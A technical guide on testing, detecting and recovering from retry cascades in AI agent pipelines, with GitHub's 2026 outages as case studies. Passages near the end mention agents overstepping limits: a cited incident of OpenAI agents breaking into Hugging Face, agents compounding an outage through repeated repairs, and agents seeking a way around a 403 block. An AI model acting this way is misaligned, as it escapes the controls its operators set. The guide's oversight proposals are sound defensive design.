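Agent sessions are partly open. An agent waits for one answer before it makes its next call, but new tasks arrive whether or not the old ones have finished.

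In the partly open model, a user who receives an answer sends another request with probability p, so a session averages 1 / (1 − p) requests. For the recorded coding sessions, with about 33 calls each, p is about 0.97. Schroeder and colleagues found that a partly open system with a high p behaves much like a closed one, but they compared response times at a fixed server load. Their finding does not justify a closed test for agents, because a closed test cannot reproduce the build-up of sessions that follows a surge.

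#### How a closed test hides the failure

Suppose a request to the price pipeline normally takes five minutes. At ten requests a minute, 50 are in progress, so a team might simulate 50 buyers who each start a new request when their last one ends. If the search tool then stalls and every request takes the full 15 minutes, the simulated buyers start only 50 / 15 ≈ 3.3 requests a minute.

| | Simulated buyers (closed) | Real buyers (partly open) |
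|---|---|---|
| New requests a minute | 3.3 | 10 |
| Searches a minute | 67 | 200 |
| Attempts a minute, with three per search | 200 | 600 |
| Search tool's capacity | 400 | 400 |

The closed test's load falls by two-thirds when the pipeline is overloaded, so the backlog clears and the pipeline passes. With real buyers, the backlog would keep growing.

Brooker (2023), in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, simulated a similar effect on a server that was busy 80% of the time. It answered most requests in about 0.1 milliseconds, but one in a thousand took 10 milliseconds. With a single closed client, 99% of requests finished within a millisecond, but with open arrivals the 99th percentile rose to over 25 milliseconds because requests queued behind the slow ones. When Brooker made clients retry after 15 milliseconds, which looks generous in the closed test, the queue grew without limit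 under open arrivals.

Closed generators are easy to use by accident, because the simplest test program sends a request, waits for the answer and repeats. Most of the web workload generators that Schroeder and colleagues surveyed were closed, and their documentation often did not make this clear.

A partly open generator takes a list of sessions, each with a start time and a series of calls. It starts every session on schedule and sends each later call once the previous answer arrives and the recorded tool time passes. Lu and colleagues replayed their coding sessions this way. The calls should go through the pipeline's real client library and harness, or the test will leave out their retries.

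### Design the test for the price pipeline

The price pipeline needs two kinds of pulse. A stall in the search tool tests the retry rules, and a surge of buyers tests the rest of the pipeline. Both should run on test copies with the same capacity limits, because other pipelines share the real search tool.

#### Stall the search tool

The table gives the calculated results at the normal rate of 200 searches a minute. In the calculation, searches time out after ten seconds, clients retry immediately, and the tool works through its queue in order, including abandoned attempts.

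| Length of stall | Three attempts, no retry budget | With a 10% retry budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Recovers | Recovers |
| 10 seconds | Recovers | Recovers |
| 20 seconds | Does not recover | Recovers |
| 60 seconds | Does not recover | Recovers in about a minute |

Without the budget, the pipeline can recover from a stall of up to 15 seconds. After 15 seconds, 50 first attempts and about 17 retries are waiting, which is ten seconds of work for the tool. A longer stall starts the same retry loop as in the earlier database example.

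The team should first run the test without the budget. If the pipeline still recovers from a 60-second stall, the test is too weak or the calculation is wrong, and a pass with the budget on would be weak evidence that the budget works.

#### Send a surge of buyers

The model server limits the whole pipeline to 12 requests a minute. The grid below varies the normal load and the size of a ten-minute surge. Each cell shows how long the backlog takes to clear if there is no feedback.

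| Normal load | +50% | +100% | +300% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 requests a minute | No backlog | No backlog | 20 minutes |
| 8 requests a minute | No backlog | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 requests a minute | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 140 minutes |

A surge of 50% is realistic. In two production traces that Lu and colleagues examined, the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16–49%. Their simulations also show why tests should vary the normal load. In one simulated system, a surge of 300% was needed to cause a lasting failure at half the maximum load, but only 50% near the maximum. In a smaller system, a surge of 25% was enough.

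Testers should do these runs once with the pipeline's entrance limit off and once with it on. With the limit on, the pipeline should refuse excess requests immediately and have almost no backlog. The runs with the limit off show what happens if the limit is wrong or the model server loses capacity.

For the +100% surge at ten requests a minute, a run could consist of 20 minutes at normal load, the ten-minute surge, 40 minutes for the backlog to clear and two 20-minute windows for the verdict. That is 110 minutes, 1,200 requests and about 30,000 model calls. A reasonable pass criterion would have two parts, both applied to each of the last two windows:

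- The share of buyers who receive a recommendation within 15 minutes is at most five percentage points below the run without a surge.
- Search attempts exceed the number of searches by at most 10%.

Each cell near the boundary needs several runs. In one set of simulations by Lu and colleagues, two of three runs stayed trapped in overload, although the runs differed only in their random arrivals. If a run fails, the team should keep it going and lower the arrival rate in steps to find the rate at which service returns, which is useful to know before a real outage.

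### Predict trouble before a live test

A full grid of live runs would take days. Models can show which settings are worth testing.

#### Start with a cheap model and check it with a more realistic one

Isaacs and colleagues built a set of tools that all start from the same short Python description of a service. The description includes the arrival rate, the number of worker threads, the queue limit, the timeout, the retry rule and how long requests take, but not what the service does.

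| Tool | Time needed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of queue and retries | Milliseconds | Shows where the system starts to get stuck |
| Markov chain | Seconds | Calculates average queues and recovery times |
| Simulator | Minutes | Follows individual requests and their timers |
| Emulator | Hours | Uses real servers and network software, but sleeps instead of working |
| Stress test | Hours or more | Tests the real service |

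A Markov chain is a model in which the chance of each change depends only on the current state. For the server with room for 150 requests, the diagram showed trouble once about 40 requests were queued and at least 30 were waiting to retry. The simulator then got stuck in that region, and the emulator failed in the same way. But retries made up a 20% higher share of requests in the emulator than in the simulator, and the researchers had not yet found out why.

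The paper simulates at most three dependent services and includes no stress test of a real service. It also acknowledges that operators have little use for the models' predictions until a test of the actual system confirms them.

#### Calculate which way the queue will move

The same group explains the mathematics in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025). The model tracks two numbers: u, the requests at the server, and v, the requests waiting to retry, which the paper calls the orbit. Averaging the model's transition rates gives

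change in u per second = λ + αv/τ − μ

change in v per second = λ × r(u) − (1 − α × r(u)) × v/τ

Here, λ is the arrival rate, μ the capacity and τ the timeout. With ρ retries allowed, α is ρ / (ρ + 1). The function r(u) is the probability that a new request times out when u requests are already present.

When the queue is short, r(u) is close to zero, so the orbit empties and the queue shrinks if λ is below μ. When the queue is long, r(u) is close to one, so the orbit settles at λτ(ρ + 1) and the server receives λ(ρ + 1) attempts a second. The queue keeps growing if that rate exceeds μ, which is the earlier recovery condition in another form. Without retries, the model has only one lasting state for each load.

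In the main example, a server that can handle 10 requests a second receives 9.5. It has room for 100 requests, and each request times out after nine seconds and can be retried three times. After a 200-second surge, the simulated queue stayed full for at least another 600 seconds. The model predicted that the system would recover quickly if arrivals were cut to 8 a second, and a simulation confirmed this.

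The simple recovery condition would have required fewer than 2.5 requests a second, which is probably too strict here because the queue is short. Even when the queue is full, requests wait only about ten seconds, so some still finish before the timeout.

The model needs adjusting before its numbers are useful. Alvaro and colleagues had to change the timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds and the arrival rate from 9.5 to 9.43 to match the simulator. They also give the turning point as a queue of about 65 requests in one passage and about 100 in another, so such a figure is better used as a starting point for tests than as a safe limit.

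A second example has two servers in a row. The calculation showed that the system could take around 10 million seconds, or almost four months, to settle, even though the diagram looked stable. The first server receives 0.5 requests a second with up to six attempts each, and the second allows up to four attempts for each of those. Multiplying these gives a worst case of 12 attempts a second for a server that can handle 2.8.

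The method averages different kinds of requests and assumes that a server waits while the next one works. It also cannot represent cycles between servers, so it would leave out the step where the ranking agent sends prices back to a research agent for checking.

#### Look for components that destabilise each other

Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that Markov chains have no memory, although past events affect what a real system does next. They use their own method to look for metastable faults, the design weaknesses that make metastable failures possible.

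The designer gives each component a "potential", a number that measures how far the component is from a good state. For a server, this could be the number of queued requests above what it can handle in one step. A component's actions must never raise its own potential. The designer then checks whether those actions can raise another component's potential or stop it from falling, because a cycle of such effects is a metastable fault.

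The researchers proved that, if their model's assumptions hold, only a system with such a cycle can have a metastable failure. That system may still recover, depending on the order in which it does its work. Their modelling language, Nyx, runs a simplified version of the system many times after random shocks and plots the direction in which it tends to move.

They applied this to the gaming platform whose number of active servers kept oscillating. After some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to send their regular status messages. The cluster manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke replacements. But waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the replacements faced the same overload once they were awake. Nyx took about three minutes to produce a diagram of the oscillation from 1,000 simulated runs. The researchers then proved that the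 system would recover with a new manager that waits until the replacements are awake before putting servers to sleep. The proof covers a simplified model, and they do not report testing the new manager on the platform.

The price pipeline may contain a similar cycle between the reviewer and an overloaded search tool, so the surge test should include the reviewer.

The method can find only cycles among factors the designer included in the model. The researchers cite a case in which a failed air conditioner made a server overheat. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, a load balancer classified it as idle and sent it more work, and the overheating continued. Few designers would have included temperature in the model.

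### Can these models describe an agent that changes its plan?

The components in all these case studies follow fixed rules. For example, a client always resends the same request after a set time. An agent instead chooses how to respond to each error.

The simulators could represent this, because their clients are ordinary programs that could choose at random between several responses. The Markov chain could include average rates for each response, but not an agent's memory of earlier errors. Finding the probabilities is harder, because an engineer can read a retry limit in the code but not what a model will do. Replaying recorded sessions does not reveal them either, because a replay makes the next recorded call regardless of the answer it receives.

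#### A proposal: measure the responses and put them in the model

One solution would be to replace the fixed retry rule with response frequencies measured in fault tests, though none of the studies above has tried this.

Suppose the team makes all five of a research agent's searches fail, repeats this many times, and records what happens next.

| Response to five failed searches | Share of cases | New searches |
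|---|---|---|
| The agent tries five reworded searches | 30% | 5 |
| The agent makes five lookups in the supplier directory | 35% | 0 |
| The agent gives up and the orchestrator repeats the task | 10% | 5 |
| The agent reports a missing price and the orchestrator accepts it | 25% | 0 |

These shares are invented for illustration. Each failed round of searches leads to an average of m = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.4 new rounds. If those fail too, and agents keep responding in the same way, the total number of rounds for each planned one is

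1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m) ≈ 1.67

During a full outage, the search tool would therefore receive about 333 searches a minute instead of 200, even if the harness never retried. That is below its capacity of 400. But if the orchestrator repeated the task in 25% of cases instead of 10%, m would be 0.55 and the load would reach 444. The directory would be overloaded even at the original shares, because it would receive about 117 lookups a minute and can handle only 60.

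The team could then put the frequencies into a simulator, apply the same pulses and look for settings where the pipeline does not recover. The team would need separate frequencies for each type of error, and for first and later failures, because a few agents that repeat a call many times can matter more than the average. Measuring a share of about 30% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 failed rounds. The team would also have to repeat the measurements whenever the model or its prompt changed.

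The main weakness of this approach is that agents may respond differently during a real overload. Searches may fail only partially, and copies of one model may all switch tools at once, which independent random choices would not reproduce. A few pulse tests with live agents would show how much these differences matter. If the live agents send many more searches than the simulated ones, the team should measure the frequencies again during the pulse.

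## Detect a cascade and restore service

A pipeline that has passed every pulse test can still face a fault or surge larger than any the team tested. Operators then need to notice the cascade while the backlog is small, find what keeps the cascade going, and stop that before they let work back in.

### Watch for work that produces nothing

Most monitoring tracks one component at a time. The signals below either compare the work the whole pipeline does with the results it delivers or measure its unfinished work.

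| Signal | Normal in the price pipeline | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per search | Close to 1 | It stays at 1.1, the most the retry budget allows |
| Goodput as a share of throughput | Nearly 100% of completed searches reach an agent that is still waiting | Below 90% |
| Age of the oldest waiting search | Under a second | Over nine seconds |
| Open requests | About 50 | The number rises while arrivals stay steady |
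| Model tokens per finished request | The team's own average | Twice that average |
| Near-identical calls by one agent | Two or fewer | Three or more in a row |

These limits are starting points that a team should adjust to its own normal traffic. Nine seconds is the longest useful wait for a search with a ten-second timeout. A retry budget keeps attempts per search at 1.1 however bad the failure gets, so the gateway should also count the retries it refuses.

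The number of tokens used per finished request rises in many kinds of cascade, because repeated and abandoned model calls use tokens without finishing anything. It also rises briefly in a harmless surge, because new requests use tokens several minutes before they finish.

Reworded searches do not raise attempts per search, so near-identical calls need a separate count. The harness can count an agent's searches for the same supplier and product, whatever their wording.

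### Why the usual measures mislead

Both low and high utilisation can be misleading. The model server that Lu and colleagues tested looked mostly idle before a surge caused a lasting failure. After the surge, memory on the processor that generates answers was 97% full, but only half as many requests were generating text as in the run without a surge. Requests still waiting for prompt processing held two-thirds of that memory.

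The ratio of working set to cache size was a clearer signal in one pair of tests by Huang and Liu. It was about 0.6 before the burst, 1.4 five minutes after the burst ended, and 4.8 at the end of the run. In the matching run without a burst, it never exceeded 0.83.

The cache hit rate is harder to interpret by itself. In two of their runs on SGLang, it fell below 30% for about a minute and then recovered without help. The size of a burst did not determine the outcome either, since bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused lasting failures while one of 17 did not. A low hit rate is more worrying if the number of open sessions keeps rising after arrivals return to normal.

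Retries can hide failures and make error rates look good. In an August 2025 incident at GitHub, retries at first masked a connection fault in the search system, and then the retry queues overwhelmed the load balancers (GitHub, 2025). Teams should therefore record how often first attempts fail, as well as how often calls fail after all their retries.

Averages hide failures too. During an incident on May 4, 2026, at most about 1.3% of requests to GitHub returned a server error, although the company gave pull requests (proposed code changes) its most severe status, according to its May availability report (GitHub, 2026). The company now measures failures to merge, review and comment separately, because many successful reads could hide failing writes, according to its August report (GitHub, 2026).

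Raw throughput includes work that no one can use. In the surge test by Lu and colleagues, throughput fell far less than goodput. Some counters also miss abandoned work, as vLLM's prompt-token counter did.

A count of finished tasks can be out of date. On August 20, 2026, a database outage delayed status updates for tasks run by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, but the tasks ran to completion. An orchestrator that treated a missing status as a failure would have delegated finished tasks again.

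### GitHub's outage of August 17, 2026

GitHub's August outage shows how one cascade can start another. The account below combines the company's August report with its status page, which Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) reproduces.

Traffic reached a new peak that day. In the Central US data centre, a sidecar (a helper program that handles a service's network traffic) reached its limit on simultaneous requests. It should have scaled up, but the scaling policy monitored only the service. Requests backed up, and four load-balancer nodes ran out of capacity for network connections. Many services checked users' identities through those nodes, so authentication slowed down or failed across the site, and retries added to the load.

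At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of the downloads of archives and raw files.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:28 | Errors and delays begin |
| 16:36 | Most services have recovered |
| 17:34 | GitHub reports remaining problems across numerous services |
| 18:03 | GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, recovers |
| 19:13 | Engineers have partly disabled authentication retries and see an improvement |
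| 21:02 | The Copilot Token Service recovers |
| 21:15 | GitHub closes the incident |

#### The second storm

Engineers moved some of the failing traffic to Northern Virginia, which served it successfully. They then paused the load-balancer software on all four saturated nodes at once, and most services recovered immediately.

The Copilot Token Service did not. It issues the temporary credentials (tokens) that programs need to use Copilot. Late replies from one internal address had exposed a bug in the code editor VS Code that could make it send many extra requests after a single failure and enter a retry loop. Requests to the service rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Copilot still worked in GitHub's command-line tool and app, which is consistent with a fault in particular clients.

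The token service recovered almost four and a half hours after most other services. This delay resembles a metastable failure, with retries sustaining the outage after the trigger ended. However, GitHub does not call it a metastable failure or say when the late replies stopped, so the trigger may have continued after most other services recovered.

Engineers could not repair every user's editor during the outage, so they had to stop the retry storm on their own side. They reduced retries at the gateway and blocked token requests at the load balancers with a 403 Forbidden error. They then let traffic back in one site at a time.

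Hochstein (2026) points out in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* that such measures are possible only if the tools for them already exist. GitHub's engineers could block one type of request, but they had to change the gateway's retry rule through a pull request. A pipeline team should have a switch for retries that works even when the pipeline and its deployment system are down.

#### What agents had to do with it

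GitHub attributes its rapid growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. Vlad Fedorov, its chief technology officer, reported that monthly commits (saved code changes) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Agents therefore probably helped bring the system close to its limits, but a bug in ordinary client code, not a model, caused the tenfold storm of requests.

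Fedorov called the outage a capacity failure and wrote that no code or configuration change had caused it. This is compatible with the misconfigured scaling policy if the policy had been wrong for some time. *GitHub Outage* (2026), a blog post, quotes both Fedorov and an objection from Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who worked on overload protection at Google. He argues that some part of a large system will always run out of capacity, so the real defect is that the system collapses instead of rejecting its least important traffic. A reader of the post replied that GitHub would struggle to decide which paying customers' work matters least.

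Forero Cuervo's argument is stronger for the second storm, because few services keep ten times their normal capacity in reserve. GitHub plans both to correct its scaling policies and to review the retry limits in its gateways and clients.

### Restore an agent pipeline in order

Agent pipelines need an extra stage that GitHub's token service did not, because their open sessions hold unfinished work and keep making calls. A sensible order is:

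1. Stop new sessions, including scheduled ones.
2. Stop retries at every layer, along with repeated delegations.
3. Pause open sessions between calls.
4. Save each session's state, then end the sessions that are not worth resuming.
5. Clear stale work from the queues.
6. Readmit work in steps.

No experiment has tested this whole sequence, but Lu and colleagues restored service by ending leftover sessions, and Huang and Liu did so by pausing open sessions.

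Blocking new requests first also shortens recovery. Suppose 50 open requests in the price pipeline all have to start again, and the model server can complete 12 requests a minute. If ten new requests keep arriving every minute, the backlog shrinks by only two a minute and takes 25 minutes to clear, which is longer than buyers will wait. If new requests are blocked, it clears in about four minutes.

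#### Stop retries with an error that clients obey

The error code can determine whether a client backs off. On May 5, 2026, GitHub's system for creating virtual machines hit an internal rate limit but did not back off because its backoff rule did not cover the error code returned. On August 17, a 403 response worked better because it did not trigger the token clients' retry loop.

An agent might look for a way around an unexplained 403 error, so the harness should replace it with a clear message, such as "Search is closed until 14:30. Save your work and stop."

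#### Choose which sessions to keep

As with admission, a team should decide about a buyer's whole request. These rules would suit the price pipeline:

- If an order or email may already have gone out, keep the session's record and establish the outcome before resuming or ending anything.
- Keep requests that can still meet their deadline, starting with those closest to completion.
- Between two similar requests, resume the one with the shorter conversation, because it needs less of the cache.
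- End duplicates and requests that can no longer finish in time, and tell the buyers.

For example, a request that has used 11 of its 15 minutes and needs only the written recommendation is worth keeping. If a request has used 12 minutes and is still waiting for prices, the system should drop it and give the buyer either last week's prices, with their date, or an invitation to try again.

The rules for pausing and resuming sessions are a matter of judgement. Huang and Liu's controller paused whichever session had just finished a call and later resumed sessions in the order it had paused them. This avoids interrupting a running call, but it does not account for deadlines or how much work remains.

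#### Why restarting everything can bring the failure back

A restart often ends a retry storm because it empties the queues, but it also empties the prefix cache and makes sessions start together. If the team restarted all 50 requests at once, 200 research agents would soon send 1,000 searches. The search tool can complete only about 67 before the rest time out, so the restart would create a backlog that sustains a retry loop unless something limits retries.

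Huang and Liu cleared the cache and interrupted the running requests, much as a restart or model update would. One of five vLLM runs then failed persistently, with no extra traffic. More new sessions had arrived while the cache was refilling in that run than in the other four. With the memory budget on, none of three runs failed. The number of runs is small, but the results support the researchers' advice to admit sessions gradually after a restart. Three runs on SGLang recovered without a budget, so the risk also depends on the server software.

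#### Clear work that nobody needs

Stale work can keep a pipeline busy after the original fault has gone. On August 6, 2026, a routine deployment briefly reduced the capacity of GitHub Actions and set off a cascade. As the main services recovered, a bug sent revoked jobs to the machines that run them. The machines kept retrying these jobs instead of taking valid ones, which kept the backlog going. Engineers had to fix the bug before they could drain the queues, and the incident lasted almost 11 hours.

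The price pipeline's harness should check that a task's request is still open and within its deadline before starting it. It should also check the saved results, because a price an agent recorded while the search tool was returning incomplete pages may be wrong, and resuming from it would carry the error into the recommendation.

#### Readmit in steps

The first step should be smaller than seems necessary. On August 26, GitHub throttled incoming events to protect an overloaded database, but initially set the throttles slightly too high. Engineers later raised them gradually and watched the effect of each increase. GitHub now plans to add an automatic circuit breaker that reduces this load when the database shows signs of stress.

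The price pipeline could accept three requests a minute, then six, eight and ten. A request takes about five minutes, so the number of open requests keeps growing for about five minutes after each increase. The team should hold each step for longer than that, perhaps ten minutes, and return to the previous step if searches wait too long or the cache hit rate falls.

Operators also have to lift limits again. During GitHub's August 6 recovery, some internal rate limits slowed work on the backlog until engineers raised them. Buyers may notice a delay even after the servers look healthy. In Huang and Liu's tests with the smaller model, the remaining queue took another 10 to 30 minutes to clear.

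### Let agents respond to incidents

People may take several minutes to answer an alert while a backlog keeps growing. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that AI agents should respond first and call a person only when they meet something new. In Tane's view, teams set high alert thresholds mainly to avoid waking engineers. An agent could check thousands of weak signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual, and prepare the evidence before anyone wakes up. Tane is building a company on this idea and therefore has a commercial interest in it.

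Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to resolve many incidents but worries about the complex ones. An agent might make things worse with one repair, then try others, and people might join only after several had failed. They would have to understand the original fault, the effects of the repairs and the agent's behaviour all at once, perhaps while the agent was still making changes. Hochstein is predicting this scenario and does not report a case of it. As evidence that agents act in unexpected ways, Hochstein cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

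#### Repairs have caused outages before

GitHub's reports show that recovery work can cause new failures whether or not AI is involved. Repair work after an Actions incident on May 5 introduced unexpected configuration data, and the next day about 17% of jobs requesting a standard machine failed. On May 7, a large database migration, part of the recovery from another incident, made copies of the database fall behind. Although those copies were not serving users, a safeguard slowed down writes, which delayed the events that start Copilot's agents.

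On May 26, an automated account-review system wrongly suspended the account that GitHub Actions uses to run jobs. For more than an hour and a half, every newly queued run failed. GitHub's remedy is a list of accounts that no automated system may suspend. GitHub does not describe the review system as an AI agent, but the same remedy would suit one.

#### How companies use agents on call

Agents already do part of this work. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude acts as the first responder to failures in the company's system for building and testing code. Claude checks each relevant alert against written rules and decides whether to page an engineer or leave the problem until morning. A rule might call for action when more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes. Claude also studies the first few days of data from a new service and suggests better rules. A wrong decision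 about paging can delay a repair or wake someone needlessly, but it does not itself change the system.

Diagnosis is harder. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says Claude is excellent at reading logs but weak at distinguishing causes from correlations. That weakness could have mattered in GitHub's outage, where users saw authentication failures but the cause was in the network. An agent that restarted the authentication servers might have added to the load.

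Opinions differ on how much an agent should be allowed to do alone. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, who founded the monitoring company OneUptime, would put an agent on call today but would not have six months earlier. Dhandala's design still has a person review the agent's code before it goes live. The host, Darin Pope, doubts that agents will be able to write and release such fixes alone in the next few years. Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for a reliability conference, proposes giving agents read-only access by default and requiring a preview, a reason and a person's confirmation for each change.

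#### Limit what the responder can change

Tane suggests a cautious first trial in which a team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access to the logs, and has it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often its engineers concluded something the agent had missed. The team should also count confident wrong diagnoses, because those would lead to harmful repairs.

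If the trial goes well, the agent could be allowed to take a few easily reversed actions that reduce load, such as closing the price pipeline to new work or switching off retries. Restarting servers, ending sessions and changing configurations should still need a person's approval. The agent should page someone as soon as it acts, and if the first action does not help within a few minutes, the harness should block further ones. Engineers also need a single switch that removes the agent's permission to make changes, so they never have to work against it.

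Finally, the responder should use a different model provider from the pipeline. Otherwise, an outage at that provider would stop both.
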